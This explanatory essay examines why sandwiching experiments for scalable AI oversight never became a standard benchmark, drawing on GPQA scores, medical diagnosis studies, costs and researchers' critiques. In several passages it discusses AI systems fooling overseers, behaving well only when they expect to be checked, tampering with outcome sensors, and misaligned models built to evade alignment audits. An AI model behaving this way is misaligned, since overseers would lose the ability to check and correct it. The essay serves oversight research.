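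Most published scores cover only the Diamond subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that the subset includes only questions that the checking experts answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. Under that rule, the checking experts scored 100% on the subset and the non-experts averaged at most 33.3%, so the figures of 34% and 65% almost certainly describe a larger set of questions. New experts would probably score above 65% on the Diamond questions, so comparing a model's Diamond score with 65% overstates how well the model does relative to experts.

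With that caution, these are some of the scores that Vals AI recorded on the Diamond questions:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in wide use when GPQA appeared | 31% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 50% |
| o1, late 2024 | 73% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 95% |

If experts score roughly 65% on GPQA, leading models stayed below them for about a year after the benchmark appeared. A careful human study can take longer than that. For example, Recchia and colleagues published a study in 2025 in which people used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023.

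The research group Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond as one of two tests for the launch of its benchmarking hub, which aimed to track models on the hardest and most informative benchmarks. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. LabIndex, citing an analysis by Epoch AI, puts the highest achievable score at about 95%, because 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid. The best score Artificial Analysis has recorded is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, so an oversight method has nothing left to recover on this test.

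Once the model outscores the experts, the gap-recovered formula even rewards failure. Suppose the floor is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, the ceiling is the experts' 65%, and a team working with the model scores 90%. The formula gives (90 − 96.3) / (65 − 96.3), or 20%, which looks like modest progress even though the team did worse than the model alone.

Cotra's own main example, health advice, may be going the same way. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. But the 21 American and British physicians, who got 19.9% right, were all generalists and had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says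 AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The article also raised the possibility that the system was good at spotting rare diseases rather than common ones.

On cases like these, a general practitioner working alone could not serve as the expert in a sandwiching test. Specialists might be able to, as might generalists with their usual books and colleagues, but Microsoft tested neither. Researchers could instead check answers against the diagnosis published with each case. Cotra had suggested something similar for stock-picking, where researchers could compare a model trained on human feedback with one trained on what prices did over the following year. She thought this reasonable in research but frightening to depend on later, when a powerful system might tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure outcomes. A known diagnosis is also not enough to judge the medical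 advice in Cotra's example, which includes what the patient should do next.

The best reply to this explanation is that researchers can still build a sandwich wherever experts outperform models. Cotra proposed sandwiching for fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key, and experts may still be ahead on many of those. For example, people with no research training could supervise a model that writes a research report, and experienced researchers could grade the result. GPQA questions and published medical cases are easy to grade because they have known answers, but a benchmark of fuzzy tasks would need experts to read and mark the work every time somebody tested a method.

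### People cost more than models

Saving time or money was a stated reason for using published answer keys in the 2022 experiment and for replacing human overseers with weaker models. The price gap has since grown. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for each question that a person spent about 20 minutes researching. GPT-5.6 Luna answers GPQA Diamond questions with 92% accuracy in 54 seconds each. At the prices and token counts that Vals AI lists, each answer costs at most 1.2 cents, less than a thousandth of what Recchia and colleagues paid. The comparison is loose, because they paid people to check a model's answer rather than sit an exam, but a closer comparison would still leave a large gap.

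They spent about $89,000 on 106 people in two conditions, which also gives a rough idea of what a standing benchmark would cost. A useful benchmark would need at least four conditions: people alone, people with the new method, open consultancy and debate. With the same number of people in each condition, a round would cost about $180,000, not including expert grading of fuzzy work. The organisers would have to repeat the round for each new generation of models.

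Each human study has also had to recruit its own participants and work out how to select and train them. One team recruited through a data-labelling company, another from a university debating club, and several through Prolific. Cotra had hoped that early projects would leave behind shared tools, including platforms on which researchers could gather good human feedback "at the push of a button". A common pool of tested overseers would have made later studies cheaper and easier to compare.

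Recchia and colleagues found that paying overseers for correct answers didn't reliably make them careful, so the organisers of a benchmark would have to pay for supervision whose quality they couldn't guarantee.

However, $180,000 is a small sum in this industry. In 2021, Cotra guessed that spending on projects that train models with human demonstrations and feedback might reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, and that other alignment research received tens of millions. One round of the benchmark would have taken less than 2% of $10 million. Cost is a good explanation of why a university group or a small team would choose model judges, but a poor explanation of why no AI company or large funder paid for a human benchmark. That has to be explained by what they preferred to do.

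### Floors move with elicitation

A floor set by the model alone depends on elicitation, meaning how well researchers draw out what the model can do, and GPQA shows how large this effect can be. Vals AI tested several models with extended reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% |
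| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025 preview) | 81.6% | 76.5% |

With reasoning off, Grok 4 Fast scores just below the experts' 65% and would suit a sandwiching test. With reasoning on, it scores 20 points above them. If a team of non-experts reached 80% with its help, they would score well above the model without reasoning but below the model with reasoning. No simple correction can fix old results, because reasoning raised one model's score by 23 points and apparently lowered another's by 5.

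Details as small as answer format matter too. Epoch AI reports that some models score below random guessing because they give their answers in the wrong format and strict marking gives them no points. A person working with such a model would understand its answer and select the matching option. The score would jump, and a careless researcher could credit the oversight method with a gain that came from correcting the format.

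Better elicitation also shrinks the gap that sandwiching was meant to measure, between what a model knows and what people can get out of it. Extended reasoning closes part of this gap without an overseer, at least on questions with definite answers. The part left for overseers is harder to specify because nobody knows exactly how much a model could do under ideal supervision.

A reader of Cotra's post raised that difficulty at the time. GPT-3 might contain a fairly accurate picture of medicine that its imitations of ordinary internet users obscured, or it might contain a jumble of true and false statements that it could not tell apart. In the first case, good supervision could bring the knowledge out. In the second, someone would have to supply the truth from outside, which non-experts could not do. The reader thought the answer lay somewhere in between but did not know where.

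Moving floors are a poor explanation for the missing benchmark, though they do explain why the existing results aren't comparable. GPQA has the same problem and became a standard test anyway, because its users adopted conventions. Vals AI publishes its prompts and tests each model both with and without worked examples. Artificial Analysis lists the reasoning setting beside each score. Their results for Gemini 3.8 Flash are 94.4% and 95.3%, close enough for most purposes. Oversight researchers could have fixed a prompt, a reasoning setting and a date too.

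### Other work came first

Cotra expected commercial incentives to work against sandwiching. Companies would choose the easiest profitable tasks, make the model bigger if that helped, and have no reason to turn down the best supervisors. She guessed that without a deliberate push, such work would be delayed by a couple more years.

Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, did not commit to such a push. Her post gave her personal view, and she wrote that the organisation was very uncertain whether to prioritise the work and was not seeking grant applications for it. When a reader asked why, given that several respected researchers were already doing similar things, she answered that Open Philanthropy had not yet decided how the work ranked against other uses of its time and money.

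The reviewer who looked back at the post 20 months later blamed the research culture. Many people were fine-tuning models with human feedback to get particular behaviour from them, but in the reviewer's opinion, the idea of deliberately handicapping a project to understand it better didn't spread. Although this is one person's impression, it fits the record of studies, in which no team trained a model on human overseers' judgments while keeping experts out.

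One commenter had predicted the opposite in 2021, worrying that projects like Cotra's would bring so much prestige and so many jobs that newcomers would abandon conceptual research for them. An OpenAI researcher wrote that the proposal resembled work the company was already doing. Interest in experiments did grow, but much of it went to oversight with models in every role. People can use incentives to explain almost any outcome after the fact, so this explanation deserves some suspicion.

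Few people were also available to do this work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members. These figures are rough, and the post argued that the field needed more people, but a field of that size would struggle to maintain a benchmark that needs human participants, expert graders and regular updates.

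By 2025, Anthropic, which had run the first sandwiching experiment, was prioritizing a different kind of test. Its *Putting up Bumpers* outlines a plan for the first systems with human-expert abilities in important fields. Scalable oversight is one part of fine-tuning in this plan, along with human ratings, ratings written by models and rewards for good outcomes. The plan relies mainly on alignment audits, in which researchers search a model for signs of bad intentions. They use many methods at once, including tools that examine the model's internal workings. If an audit finds a problem, the developers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again.

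The essay's reason for this order is that the problems motivating scalable oversight are likely to become serious once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning. Until then, people can still spot-check a model's work, and it is more urgent to notice if training has gone wrong.

Audits can obtain a known right answer without experts such as doctors or physicists. A team of researchers deliberately builds a misaligned model and tries to get it past every check. Because they built the flaw, they know whether the auditors have found it. This convenience may be part of the appeal, although Anthropic does not say so. As with sandwiching, the evidence of safety is only indirect, even if the team fails to get its model through, because a model can be misaligned in too many ways to try them all.

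Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also give sandwiching a supporting role. They have considered how AI systems might develop alignment methods, with people checking the methods by experiment. Sandwiching is one of the experiments they list, along with honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. In sandwiching, people with extra context check some data, and the researchers test whether a model trained on feedback from people without that context gives the same results.

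The institute's researchers mainly argue that if people trust an AI-written method only because it passed certain tests, they need a good argument that passing those tests means the method is safe. The researchers think this argument must be as strong as the one people would demand for a method they had written themselves. A sandwiching score would then be one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument, and nobody would need it for rankings.

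The idea has also spread under other names. Some researchers test whether they can control how a model behaves when it moves from questions that 10-year-olds can answer to questions that need a PhD. Others withhold some measurements from the people supervising a model and use them afterwards to check the result, which at least one researcher considers a case of sandwiching. If these variations drew enough of the interest, the field may have had many related tests without settling on one, but the number of researchers who chose to work on them is unknown.

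### Doubts about whether success carries over

Cotra's proposal assumes that methods which work on models below expert level will keep working slightly above it. Early on, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned parts of this assumption in comments on a draft, and John Wentworth did so in comments on the published post.

Yudkowsky considered sandwiching more ambitious than eliciting GPT-3's medical knowledge. Some answers can fool people, and a capable system that searches for answers people like may find those. He saw sandwiching as a possible check on this. Researchers would try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then ask people who are harder to fool whether they had succeeded.

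The first condition he attached to the check is that researchers must not try too many times. Each time the experts reveal which methods passed, the researchers learn a little about how to satisfy those particular experts, and the check loses some of its value. In an extreme case, Wen and colleagues' automated researchers used unlimited submissions to extract the right answers. Anyone can attempt a standard benchmark as often as they like, so this condition counts against turning sandwiching into one, even if the individual experiments are sound.

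Yudkowsky's other conditions are that the model must not be too capable and must not anticipate that better-informed people will check its answers, since a model able to recognise a test could behave well only there. He also wanted researchers to spell out which facts about their experiment might not hold later, because a method that relied on them could then fail. For instance, the model might have been unable to model human psychology in detail, or the researchers might have trained it only lightly against its overseers' judgments.

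Cotra replied that she had emphasised easily fooled overseers because the problem is concrete and it is "very easy to tell if you've made progress". Later experiments support that remark less than the rest of her case. Researchers could usually tell whether people had improved with help, but the size of the improvement depended on the floor, the ceiling and the choice of judges.

Cotra had conceded that her projects were not designed to catch a model that behaves well only in training. But she expected milder forms of this behaviour to appear first, and thought that researchers with experience of aligning real models would be better placed to study them.

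Hubinger worried that making a model give really useful medical advice would waste a great deal of effort on engineering unrelated to alignment. He would have preferred researchers to work directly on getting models to tell people everything they know. Cotra replied that usefulness was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that they should skip the product work. She also feared that a campaign for honest models would lead people to correct errors that anyone could spot. Hubinger said this last point made him more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, though he still expected some useless product engineering.

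Wentworth was the most pessimistic. He put the chance at 80% that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that works across subjects without a major conceptual advance. He compared it to a business owner who doesn't know the law drafting a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. An owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually get a much better contract than the two of them together. People have faced this problem for centuries, and Wentworth saw no good solution.

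Cotra thought that researchers had not worked on the problem enough to know whether it was fairly easy or very hard. Another researcher suggested that a business owner could perhaps match the expert by studying the relevant law for a year. That is normally impractical, but a large team of AI copies of the owner, each taking a small part of the problem, might make it practical. This depends on whether people can divide such problems usefully, which the researcher did not claim to know.

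Wentworth's prediction has held so far, but it has hardly been tested. No human study has run the full design in even one subject, so existing results can't show how hard the problem is.

Another objection, raised by one reader, was that sandwiching assumes people agree on what a good answer is, as they mostly do in medicine. On a moral question such as abortion, non-experts and experts may disagree without either group being mistaken, so there is no reason to help non-experts reproduce the experts' judgments. Wentworth considered such disagreements a minor part of AI safety. Even so, the objection limits a benchmark to fuzzy tasks where people share a standard for good answers.

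Cotra later published an essay on how training with naive safety measures could end in an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about sandwiching. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic, and that she had chosen naive measures as a contrast with better ones. She said that careful versions of debate, or of methods that use AI assistance to strengthen human judgment, could make a significant difference, and that a framework like sandwiching could test them.

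These objections probably didn't discourage many people, because the critics wanted the experiments to happen. Yudkowsky agreed with Cotra's description of his view as "cautious relative optimism", and said that if a proposal as good as the 2020 summarisation project went unfunded, he would look for money elsewhere. Wentworth expected empirical work on the problem to be valuable even if it failed, since the failures might lead to some of the conceptual progress he thought was missing.
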